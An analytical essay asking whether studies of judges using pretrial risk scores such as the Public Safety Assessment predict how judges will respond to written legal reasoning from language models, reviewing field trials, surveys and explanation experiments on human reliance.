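# Does what we know about judges and risk scores apply to judges who receive written reasoning from language models?

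## What a judge receives: a risk score or a page of reasoning

Courts give judges two main forms of computer-generated advice. The older is the risk score, a number or category computed from a few recorded facts that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. American judges have used such scores for years, mostly in bail, sentencing and parole, and researchers have measured how the scores affected their decisions. The newer form is written reasoning from a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers to written requests. It can take in a case file and return pages of legal analysis or a draft judgment. Far more is known about risk scores than about written reasoning. Whether the research on scores can predict how written reasoning affects judges is disputed, and much of the dispute is about what exactly the judge receives.

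### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a convenient example because its scoring rule is public. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, developed it for adults who are in jail after an arrest and whose cases are still open. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, gives the full point tables in its short guide *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

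There are nine factors: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest, earlier misdemeanor convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. In most places, staff look up the answers in local databases, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research. Each answer adds a whole number of points to up to three totals, for failure to appear, new arrest and new violent arrest. The points are based on logistic regression, a standard method for relating several facts to a yes-or-no outcome. According to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), the developers rounded the odds ratios (how much each factor multiplies the odds of the outcome) to make scoring easier.

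For example, police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date last year, and he has never served a sentence. For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. These 4 points convert to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. These 7 points convert to a 5. If he were 23, his new-arrest score would be a 4. His violence total is 2, below the 4 needed for a "violence flag". Anyone who scores the same record correctly will get the same result.

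The scores become a recommended outcome only through local policy. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells each jurisdiction to draw up a grid that matches every pair of scores to a presumptive level of release, from no conditions to regular check-ins or electronic monitoring. The City of New Orleans, for instance, has a grid with five risk levels, and a violence flag moves the defendant up by one. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a laboratory study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, judges receive the scores and a colour-coded recommendation, from green to red, before or during the hearing. The judge remains free to decide otherwise.

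Judges often have reason to depart from the score. Someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, as the guide to the matrix points out, and many jurisdictions add instructions for such cases. The guide also says judges should weigh the seriousness of the charge, what the lawyers and victims tell them, and the defendant's job, housing and family. So the score covers only a small part of what a judge considers at a bail hearing.

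### How a language model drafts legal analysis

A language model starts from a request and any documents the user supplies, and builds its answer by repeatedly sampling from a probability distribution over possible continuations. The same request can therefore produce different text on different occasions, as *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) stresses in its survey of courts in Brazil, China and the United States.

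Many legal tools first search a defined collection, such as the trial record or a database of judgments, for the passages most relevant to the request, a step called retrieval. The model then receives those passages along with the request and writes its answer from them, often with links to the sources.

In *Judging AI* (2025), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal district judge in Texas, describes testing a language model on a case he had presided over. The trial concerned a Texas election law and involved about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. After his chambers had published its own findings, he asked a document-review tool running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for an opinion on one free-speech claim. The tool produced 1,685 document summaries and then a 12-page narrative, of which two or three pages were relevant. The rest dealt with other parts of the law, and with parties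 who were not challenging the provision or had already left the case. The parties disputed which legal standard applied, and the model adopted the one the plaintiffs proposed. Rodriguez had adopted the same standard, but he suspected that the model chose it because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs.

That model is old by now, and the relevance problem may well have shrunk, but what Rodriguez did next matters more here. He rewrote his request to name the provision, the parties and the topics he wanted, and dropped the demand for legal conclusions. By his own account, he had to build some of his own judgments about the case into the wording. Judges don't write requests to the PSA, but the advice they get from a language model depends partly on what they already think the case is about.

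Some courts have built drafting into their own systems. Ferrari and her co-authors describe ASSIS, a tool of the Rio de Janeiro state court that drafts decisions at a judge's request, based on the case file and case law. Brazil's second-highest court has a similar tool called Logos. Ferrari, a federal judge, helped write a national rule of March 2025 that requires a human to review generated text before it enters a decision and forbids judges to ask a model how a case should be decided.

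### The two as advice

| | Public Safety Assessment | Analysis or draft from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two scores, a possible flag and a release level | Often several pages |
| Reasons | Only the nine answers and their points | Argument in prose, usually with citations |
| What a judge can check | Nine facts and some addition | Each citation, quotation, factual claim and inference |
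| Fit to the case | The same nine questions for everyone | Draws on the file and follows the request |
| Use in the judgment | A fact to mention; the judge supplies the reasons | Text the judge can paste in and edit |
| Later outcome | Court attendance and arrests, for released defendants only | Usually nothing, or at best an appeal |

The row on checking refers to the time and skill it takes to find out whether a piece of advice is correct. Anyone with the defendant's record can confirm in minutes that staff added up a PSA score correctly. That doesn't establish whether the defendant will come back to court, which the instruments predict only moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. (AUC is the chance that the tool ranks a random person who went on to fail above a random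 person who did not; 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect.) With written analysis, a judge can quickly confirm that a cited case exists by following a link. Establishing that the case supports the claim it is cited for takes a lawyer's time, and noticing an argument the model left out takes longer still.

Outcomes are also an imperfect test of risk scores. In the places where researchers developed the PSA, people with the lowest scores succeeded about 90% of the time, so one missed hearing by such a person doesn't show that the score was wrong. Checking whether the scores are accurate requires a large group of defendants, and nobody learns what would have happened if those who stayed in jail had been released. Even so, a missed court date is a comparatively clear benchmark, while the legal correctness of an opinion is very hard to measure. This is partly why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk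 assessment for their review. They left out document generation, so their findings apply only to judges who receive scores.

The table does not show that written reasoning may lack a clear recommendation. A draft judgment for the claimant contains one, but a memo on the law of standing may contain none, or may favor one side only implicitly. It is then unclear what "following the advice" would mean.

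### How many judges use these tools

The best count for the United States comes from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025, they sent a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 responded.

Of those judges, 61.6% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common tool was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database, which 38.4% had tried, while 28.6% had tried ChatGPT. Among the 110 judges who answered a question about what they used AI for, the most common purpose was legal research, at 30.0%. Only two (1.8%) used it to draft documents that they file in cases, and five (4.5%) used it to inform decisions.

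The answers are not entirely consistent. When asked what they used AI for, 51% of the judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", although only 38.4% had answered "never" for every tool on the list. Fifteen of the judges who ticked that box had earlier reported using at least one of the listed tools: seven rarely, five monthly and three weekly. They may have forgotten, or they may not think of a search feature inside Westlaw as AI. The researchers give a margin of error of about nine percentage points for the whole sample, which does not account for the possibility that judges with strong feelings about AI were more likely to reply or that some were reluctant to admit using it. Six appeals judges responded, too few to represent their courts.

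Written reasoning from language models probably reaches more American federal judges than the 1.8%, because a research tool that answers a legal question in paragraphs, with cases attached, supplies written reasoning even if nobody calls it a draft. Such reasoning can also reach judges through their clerks. In all, 39.8% of judges reported that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and a few admitted that they did not know what their staff did. But one in five formally prohibited AI use in chambers, and one judge who permits it wrote that "we specifically do not allow AI to reason or write for us".

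Judges' use of AI is also changing. In 2025 Rodriguez wrote that he did not use generative AI to draft any order he filed. By April 2026 he had told the *Washington Post* that he sometimes does, in areas he knows well and after he has decided (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). Wu also described a one-year pilot in the Los Angeles County Superior Court of a tool from Learned Hand, a start-up that builds AI for judges. The company told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court were using its product.

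### Measuring reliance

Counting users does not show how the advice affects decisions. The obvious next measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the recommendation. The override rate is the share that depart from, or override, the recommendation.

How often judges agree or disagree with a tool's recommendations does not measure the tool's influence on them. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and a tool recommends release for 80%. If the two were independent, they would still match in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Because both consider the criminal record, they will match more often than that, even if the judge never reads the recommendation. To measure influence, researchers need to know what judges decide without seeing the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to compare the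 PSA's recommendations with a judge's decisions made with and without them.

A better measure is the switch rate: among cases where the judge's own view differs from the advice, the share in which the judge changes to the advice. But switching can be good or bad. Over-reliance means following wrong advice when the judge alone would have decided rightly. Under-reliance means rejecting right advice and deciding wrongly. For a decision with two possible outcomes, one of them correct, the overall effect is:

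net change in correct decisions = (cases where the judge is wrong and the advice right × switch rate there) − (cases where the judge is right and the advice wrong × switch rate there)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the judge alone would be wrong and the advice right in 200, and the judge would be right and the advice wrong in 100. The judge and the advice agree in the other 700, where the formula assumes that the advice changes nothing. If judges switch to the advice in 10% of the cases in each group where they disagree with it, they correct 20 decisions and make 10 worse, a net gain of 10 correct decisions per 1,000. They still wrongly reject the advice in 180 cases (under-reliance) and wrongly follow it in 10 (over-reliance).

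Agreement in this example rises from 70% to 73%. An observer who saw only the 73% could not tell whether the advice had changed any decisions. The overall switch rate, 10% (30 of 300 disagreements), would not show whether the changes were improvements. The courts would gain 30 correct decisions if all the switches were toward right advice and lose 30 if all were toward wrong advice.

The break-even point depends on how good the advice is compared with the judge. Here, when the two disagree, the advice is right twice as often as it is wrong, so it does harm only if judges are more than twice as likely to switch when it is wrong. If fluent prose raised the rate of switching to wrong advice to 25% and left the rate for right advice at 10%, the net effect would be 20 − 25, a loss of five correct decisions. Whether more persuasive advice helps or harms a court therefore depends on how much it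 increases switching to right advice and to wrong advice.

The formula requires a correct answer, which a researcher can write for a test case but seldom has for a live one. It does not fit awards of damages, because a judge can move an award part of the way toward the advice. It also does not account for a judge who keeps their own decision but adopts the reasons in the advice, which is not possible with a risk score.

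### What transfer requires

Transfer means using a finding about one kind of advice to predict the effect of another kind. Statisticians treat this as a problem of external validity, which means whether a result holds outside the study that produced it. Following Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman's work, one can ask about four dimensions: the advice, the people, the setting and the outcome measured.

The two kinds of advice differ in every row of the table above. The judges studied may differ too, since most research on risk scores comes from the United States, while the first large field trial of a language model in courts took place among judges in Pakistan. A judge at a first bail hearing gets the score before or during the hearing and has to rule on release, while a judge writing up a civil trial may have weeks, a clerk, and two sets of opposing briefs. Studies of scores typically record whether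 the judge released the defendant or set cash bail, and whether the defendant returned to court, but these outcomes don't measure whether a judgment is legally sound.

Findings about risk scores may still apply to written reasoning, even though the two differ on all four dimensions. Doctors apply findings about one drug to another when they know that both work in the same way, and we could do the same here if scores and written reasoning influence judges through the same mechanism. Knowing why judges override scores is therefore more useful than knowing how often they do. The bail data do not distinguish between two judges who override a score for different reasons. One may do so because the score leaves out the defendant's job and family, and she might well listen to an analysis that discusses both. The other may do so because he trusts his own reading of the case above anything a machine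 produces, and he would probably override twelve pages of analysis too.

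## The view that written advice will move judges as little as risk scores did

If judges override risk scores mainly because they trust their own reading of a case, they will treat a language model's memo much as they treated a score, and it will have little effect on their decisions. The research on risk scores would then be a fair guide to how language models will affect courts. Of the three main views on whether that research transfers, this one has the most field data behind it, but the data can't establish its premise about why judges override the scores.

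### Why a judge might discount a memo too

This view holds that a judge will treat a memo from a language model as one more brief. She signs the decision and answers for it on appeal and, in many American states, at the next election. She is also used to prose that tries to persuade her. A contested motion usually comes with two fluent briefs that can't both be right, so a judge who adopted whatever she had just read would not last long in the job.

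Psychologists call the wider habit advice discounting, the tendency to give someone else's view less weight than one's own. They usually measure it with numerical estimates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A judge who has 24 months in mind, hears a suggestion of 36 and settles on 27 has given the advice a weight of 3/12, or 0.25. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it scores 1. In experiments, people tend to stop well short of halfway, even when the adviser knows as much as they do and splitting the difference would serve them better. For a yes-or-no decision, the switch rate does the same job. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants predicted reoffending and then saw an algorithm's advice. They changed their prediction in 7% of cases. (That is a share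 of all cases, including those where the advice matched what they already thought, so the switch rate was higher.)

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi come close to this view. They conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most, that judges often override them, and that nothing in the record suggests over-reliance. They write that this should calm lawyers' common fears of automation bias, the tendency to lean on a machine's advice and neglect other evidence. But their review leaves out document generation. They mention language models as a possible way to draw predictions from clinical reports, and they expect this to raise new questions about measurement and deployment. Anyone who cites the review as evidence about written reasoning must also assume that the weak effect came from the judges and would have been just as weak with fuller advice.

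### The trial in Dane County

The best evidence on how a score affects decisions comes from a bail court in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they believe is the first randomized trial of its kind. A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff calculated PSA risk scores for every case, but gave the judge the printout, with the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them, only when the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defense about the person's job, family and years in the county.

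The researchers studied the choice between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return, with no upfront payment. Their data cover only the first hearing for each of 1,891 people. The agreement figures below come from the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later analysis of the same trial.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
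|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Going by the first row, the PSA did nothing. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group. But the next two rows suggest that the judge did respond, and in both directions. Fewer people had to post cash when the PSA recommended release, and more had to when it recommended cash. The two shifts cancelled out in the total. (Taken alone, only the increase in cash bail is statistically significant, and only just.)

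Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but 70% is the rate at which judges agreed with it without seeing it. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0, 95% confidence interval about 1.7 to 9.5), so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

These numbers also give a rough estimate of the switch rate. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the PSA and 24.5% with it. If seeing the recommendation never pushed the judge away from it, the judge switched in about 19% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed (5.6 ÷ 30.1), so they usually resisted the advice but sometimes followed it. The uncertainty in the agreement figure alone gives a range of about 6% to 32% for this estimate.

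Whether the switches improved the decisions is harder to establish. There are two ways to be wrong: to grant a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, and to demand cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can count the second kind, because nobody sees what those people would have done on a signature bond. Randomization gets around this. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond, and each of them either gets that bond, which researchers can observe, or has to post cash. So if one group has more successful releases, it must have fewer unnecessary demands for cash, by the same amount:

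change in error rate = change in (signature bond, then new arrest) − change in (signature bond, no new arrest)

In Imai and colleagues' counts, the share of cases with a signature bond and a new arrest fell from 22.38% to 21.31% when the judge saw the PSA, and the share with a signature bond and no new arrest rose from 52.39% to 53.06%. The error rate therefore fell by 1.07 + 0.67 = 1.74 points. The 95% interval for this unadjusted estimate runs from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 5.5. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Eli Ben-Michael and his co-authors, adjusts for age, charges and criminal history and also finds no significant change.

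The trial makes a large effect on accuracy unlikely, in either direction, but it does not rule out over-reliance. If the judge switched in 5.6% of all cases and the error rate fell by only 1.7 points, about a third of the switches followed wrong advice. If the error rate did not change, half of them did. The estimates are too imprecise to tell which is right, but over-reliance of this kind is easy to miss because good switches offset the bad ones. The Dane County defendants were protected from bad advice mainly because the judge seldom switched.

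The judge may have had good reason to depart from the PSA. In 69% of the cases where the judge decided without seeing the PSA and disagreed with its recommendation, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond. Ben-Michael and his co-authors estimate that following the PSA in every case would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. They find the judge preferable to the PSA alone if requiring cash bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. But they also found that the judge did not necessarily override the PSA in the right cases.

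Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the trial's 1,891 cases are a large sample of defendants but involve only one judge. They also argue that the design may have weakened the effect. A judge who gets a score in only half of cases, and who wants to treat like cases alike, may ignore it throughout. Or the judge may learn the score's patterns and apply them to the cases without scores, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups. If either happened, the effect could be larger in a court that gave its judges the PSA in every case. Ben-Michael and his co-authors used data from about 40% of the cases enrolled, and they present their results as an illustration of their method, with the final analysis still to come.

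### Virginia, and which overrides help

Virginia has a longer record and many more judges, though without randomization. In 2003 the state introduced a risk assessment for felony sentencing, with recommendations to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response. An earlier version of the paper, from 2019, reports that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. This resembles what happened in Dane County, where changes in opposite directions left the total almost unchanged.

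The state wanted risk assessment to lower its prison population. Judges had explicit instructions to that effect, but there was no net reduction, according to the abstract of a 2021 lecture by Stevenson published by HDSI (2021), a data science initiative at Harvard. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety either. Their simulation suggests that the legislature would have gotten what it wanted if judges had strictly followed the recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize the simulated result as shorter sentences and less incarceration, with slightly more reoffending.

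Age, marital status and employment predicted when judges were more lenient than the tool. Judges also gave longer sentences to Black defendants, which is harder to defend than the leniency. Stevenson and Doleac think the departures from the recommendations reflect goals other than preventing crime. A judge may consider a 19-year-old less blameworthy even if he is more likely to reoffend. A more accurate score won't change her mind, because she isn't disputing the risk.

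The 2019 version also reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which is the finding most favorable to the first view. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) reported something similar in Kentucky, where changes in bail setting eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. People who worry about automation bias usually assume the reverse, that users start out wary and grow dependent as the tool becomes routine. The cause of the decline is unclear. Judges may have seen the tool fail. Raji and Liu model this possibility with a judge who becomes less responsive as the share of wrong predictions she has seen rises. They also model a judge who can act on only so many high-risk warnings and starts to disregard them as they pile up. The novelty may also have worn off, or officials may have stopped pressing judges to use the tool. Each explanation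 leads to a different prediction for written reasoning. For example, a judge may learn that a prediction was wrong when the defendant is back in court within months, but she may not learn that she relied on a bad legal argument unless somebody appeals.

If judges override often, it matters whether they do it well. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) used the random assignment of cases to compare 62 bail judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study found that a subset of the judges outperformed the algorithm. The researchers then tested whether extra facts from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and where the defendant lived, helped to predict each group's decisions. They did for the judges who beat the algorithm, who were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or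 a charge of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct before trial.

In these data, some judges overrode the tool because they had noticed something relevant that it left out, and others because they had noticed something irrelevant. With 62 judges this is suggestive at best, but it complicates the first view, which is that judges have a healthy independence they will bring to any advice. A written analysis that discussed the aggravating circumstances would remove the first group's reason to override. One that explained why an out-of-state address matters little might even help the second group, if they believed it.

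The broadest evidence, which is also the weakest, comes from Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019), who combined 22 observational studies of risk assessment. The odds ratio for incarceration was 0.63. If half of a group would be locked up without the tool, that ratio implies about 39% would be locked up with it. For reoffending the ratio was 0.85, equivalent to a fall from 30% to about 27%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe both reductions as small, but the reduction in incarceration is not. However, more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias, often because courts that adopt a tool change other things at the same time, and Viljoen and her colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. These figures are therefore weak evidence that scores have large effects. Still, the description of the effects as "modest" rests mostly on a few careful studies, chiefly of one judge in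 Wisconsin and one state's sentencing courts, and the pooled estimate from the rest suggests a larger effect.

### Recommendations as cover

In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) wrote that the effects of risk tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Judges could use them for a purpose unrelated to prediction.

Suppose a judge deciding on bail releases a defendant when *p* × *B* is less than *K*, where *p* is the chance that he commits a serious crime while free, *B* is the blame she would suffer for it, and *K* is how bad she thinks it is to hold him in jail. If *p* is 0.2, *B* is 10 and *K* is 1.5, her expected blame is 2, so she holds him. Advice could change her decision by persuading her that the risk is only 0.1. A recommendation to release could also change it even if she still believed the risk was 0.2, because if he then committed a crime,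 she could point out that the official tool had recommended release. If that cut the blame in half, her expected blame would be 1 and she would release him.

In her study of bail in Kentucky, Alex Albright tried to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information in the risk score. Judges there received an explicit lenient recommendation in some cases and not in others, so she could estimate what the recommendation added. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions more common. Albright thinks this is because judges expected less blame for a visible mistake when the recommendation had been lenient. She infers this from the pattern of decisions, since nobody can observe how much blame a judge expects, but it fits the facts better than the idea that judges had learned something new about the defendant.

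If she is right, the weak effects elsewhere need reexamining. The PSA in Dane County seldom recommended more leniency than the judge already intended, so it offered judges little protection from blame for being lenient. When it recommended cash bail, a judge who released the defendant anyway would have been more open to blame. Judges did impose cash bail more often in those cases. The same increase would occur if judges took the PSA as evidence of risk, so the trial can't distinguish between the two explanations, but concern about blame may account for some of the 19%.

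Advice gives a judge cover only if other people know about it and think it respectable, and neither is true of a clerk's query to a research tool. If an American judge today defended a reversed ruling by saying that a language model had suggested it, she would make her position worse. Through this channel, then, written reasoning should influence judges less than an official score does, as the first view predicts. But if the court itself has built and endorsed the system, as with the drafting tool in Rio de Janeiro, a judge might one day have to explain why she departed from the draft.

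But the cover explanation also fits poorly with the first view's assumption that judges resist outside advice because they insist on owning their decisions. Judges who follow a recommendation because it spreads the blame are doing nearly the opposite. They would decide independently only when doing so carried little risk of blame.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) asked judges to sentence a fictional defendant from a written description. They varied whether the description included a risk assessment and whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent. The risk assessment made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one.

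The judges used the risk information differently depending on whether the defendant was poor, so an analyst who pooled the two groups would have found little effect and might have concluded that judges ignore such information. One explanation is that a judge who is thinking about blame may treat poverty as a reason for mercy, while a judge who has just read a risk assessment may treat it as a sign that the defendant will reoffend. The experiment used an invented case with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect in real courts is unknown.

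The Dane County data hint at something similar. From the counts in Imai and colleagues' paper, 79.1% of women received a signature bond without the PSA and 83.8% with it. For men, the shares were 73.6% and 71.8%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. The interval for women runs from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 12.3, and the one for men from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 2.7. Imai and colleagues also modeled the effect at different levels of risk. They found what they call "potentially suggestive" evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women regardless of risk, and stricter for men whom they classed as risky. They found no substantial effect on racial differences. I would not put much weight on any one of these subgroup results, but they give a reason to doubt that a small average effect means the scores had little influence.

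### Causes that come from the scores, and causes that come from judging

Some likely causes of the weak effect are specific to scores and would shrink or disappear with written reasoning. One is that a score mostly repackages facts the judge already has. If the Dane County judge's decisions had been independent of the PSA's recommendations, the two would have matched in about 57% of cases. They matched in 70% before the judge saw any recommendation, presumably because both were based on much the same record. A written memo can give the judge new information, for example by citing an appeals decision she hasn't read.

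Scores also leave out a lot that a written analysis can cover, such as the defendant's job and family, but a language model can discuss them only if they are in the file. Ben-Michael and his co-authors gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the same inputs as the PSA and asked it for a bare recommendation of cash bail or release. Like the PSA, it was harsher than the judge and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. Newer models might do better.

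Risk scores also come without reasons. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger, two psychologists who studied advice discounting, proposed that people favor their own opinion because they know the reasons for it and can't see the adviser's. If they are right, people discount advice partly because it lacks an argument, which written reasoning would supply. (Studies testing whether explanations make judges more receptive to a score are covered under the next view.) The rival explanation is that people think they are better than their advisers, in which case written reasoning won't help much.

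A risk score also covers only part of what a judge has to decide. Virginia's judges weighed youth and employment along with risk, and a sentencing judge may properly consider retribution and deterrence. Legal analysis can address the whole decision, so a judge can't set it aside for covering only part of it.

Other causes of resistance come from the job of judging and should persist whatever form the advice takes. The judge remains responsible for the outcome, wants to be consistent from one case to the next, and has habits that predate the tool. If she catches the tool making a bad mistake, she will probably trust it less. These are reasons to expect judges to resist written advice, and they make wholesale deference unlikely, at least where judges have time to think.

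However, an older study in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's own review counts against a general resistance to advice. Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni (1975) found that judges setting bail claimed to consider many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Prosecutors may have been anticipating what the judge would do. If so, the match overstates their influence, just as agreement with the PSA overstates the PSA's. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges give little weight to anyone's view but their own. But a prosecutor is a familiar colleague who can answer questions and share the blame. We can't tell from the research on scores whether judges will come to treat a language model more like a prosecutor or more like a risk score.

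The weak effect of risk scores therefore came only partly from the judges. The evidence gives us good reason to doubt that judges will adopt a recommendation merely because a machine produced it, but much weaker reason to expect a switch rate of 19% or less when the advice covers the whole case file and argues for its conclusion.

### Five findings that may or may not carry over

1. A tool's accuracy does not predict its effect on decisions. Strict compliance would have lowered incarceration in Virginia, according to the simulation, and actual judges with the same tool did not lower it. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or incarceration by up to 41.9%, but they simulated its decisions and did not observe judges using it. This finding has the best chance of carrying over, because it requires only that a person stand between the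 advice and the decision.

2. Average effects are modest. This depends heavily on how much the advice adds to what the judge knows, and written reasoning could add far more than a score does. It could also add material that is wrong.

3. Overrides are frequent. The Dane County judge departed from the PSA in about a quarter of cases even after seeing it. With a written draft, a judge can keep the result and change the reasons, or keep the reasons and change the result, so a comparable rate would be difficult to define, let alone predict.

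4. Effects fade. Researchers have seen this in both Virginia and Kentucky, but the cause is unclear. If judges lost faith because they saw predictions fail, the same decline would require judges to notice when a legal analysis is wrong.

5. Influence differs between groups of defendants. Some difference of this kind seems likely with written reasoning too, but its direction is anyone's guess. The PSA contains nothing about income, while a written analysis might describe a defendant's poverty at length, as a reason for mercy or as a reason for concern.

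## The view that written reasons persuade where a number does not

A judge who reads a risk score can do little except decide how far to trust it. Suppose she is 80% sure that a defendant should go home, and a tool that is right 70% of the time recommends jail. If the tool's mistakes are unrelated to hers, her odds drop from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 (4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7), which leaves her about 63% sure, so she sensibly keeps her decision. She has no reason to change her confidence further, because all she knows about the score is the tool's track record.

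Suppose a judge reads in a memo that the defendant threatened a witness last week, with a citation to the page of the police report. She may change her mind whatever she thinks of the tool that wrote the memo. She can look up the page, raise the threat at the hearing and put it in her order without having to defer to a machine.

On the second view, risk scores had little influence because they came without reasons, and written reasoning will make judges switch much more often than the roughly 19% estimated for the PSA in Dane County. Judges will also switch to wrong advice about as readily as to right advice, because a language model can write a convincing case for either. If so, the research on risk scores could badly mislead courts by reassuring them about a danger that nobody had measured.

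No one appears to have given some judges a score and others a memo about the same cases. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public answered questions with an AI's help and only some of them saw an explanation.

### The experiment behind the worry

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved decisions. But in every study they tabulated, the AI alone did better than people working with it, so anything that made people follow the AI more would have appeared to help. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate, so that following the AI blindly would not improve accuracy.

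They recruited 1,626 online workers, many of whom failed a screening test, for three tasks. In two, workers decided whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive. The third task was the closest to legal reasoning and used 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. RoBERTa, a text model of the time, got 65% of these right, and unaided people in a pilot got 67%. Everyone in the assisted groups saw RoBERTa's answer and a confidence percentage. Some also saw an argument of at most two sentences for that answer. The researchers found no software that could write reasonable arguments for such questions, so they condensed arguments from a prep book and wrote their own where the book had none.

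On all three tasks, people helped by the AI were more accurate on average than the AI alone or people alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. On the LSAT and beer questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The LSAT explanations had this effect with only two sentences of argument. The second view predicts the same pattern for judges.

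For the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and everyone learned the correct answer after each review, which is faster feedback than judges usually get. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

### An explanation as a sign of competence

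An explanation might persuade partly because people take its presence as evidence that the adviser knows the subject. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), using text from real language models. Their 308 American participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. For each question, participants saw a response from "Theta", an invented model whose text came from ChatGPT and links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Theta was right half the time. It gave a one-sentence answer, sometimes followed by a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

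| What participants saw | Gave Theta's answer when it was right | Gave Theta's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Many participants would have given the same answer as Theta without seeing it, so these percentages overstate its influence. The wrong answers also tended to sound more plausible, which is why people agreed with wrong bare answers more often than with right ones. The differences between rows show the effect of the explanation. Averaged over the versions with and without links, it raised agreement by about 9 points when Theta was right and by about 7 when it was wrong. With about 600 answers behind each average, neither increase looks like chance, but the difference between them easily could be. In this experiment,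 then, explanations raised agreement with right and wrong advice about equally.

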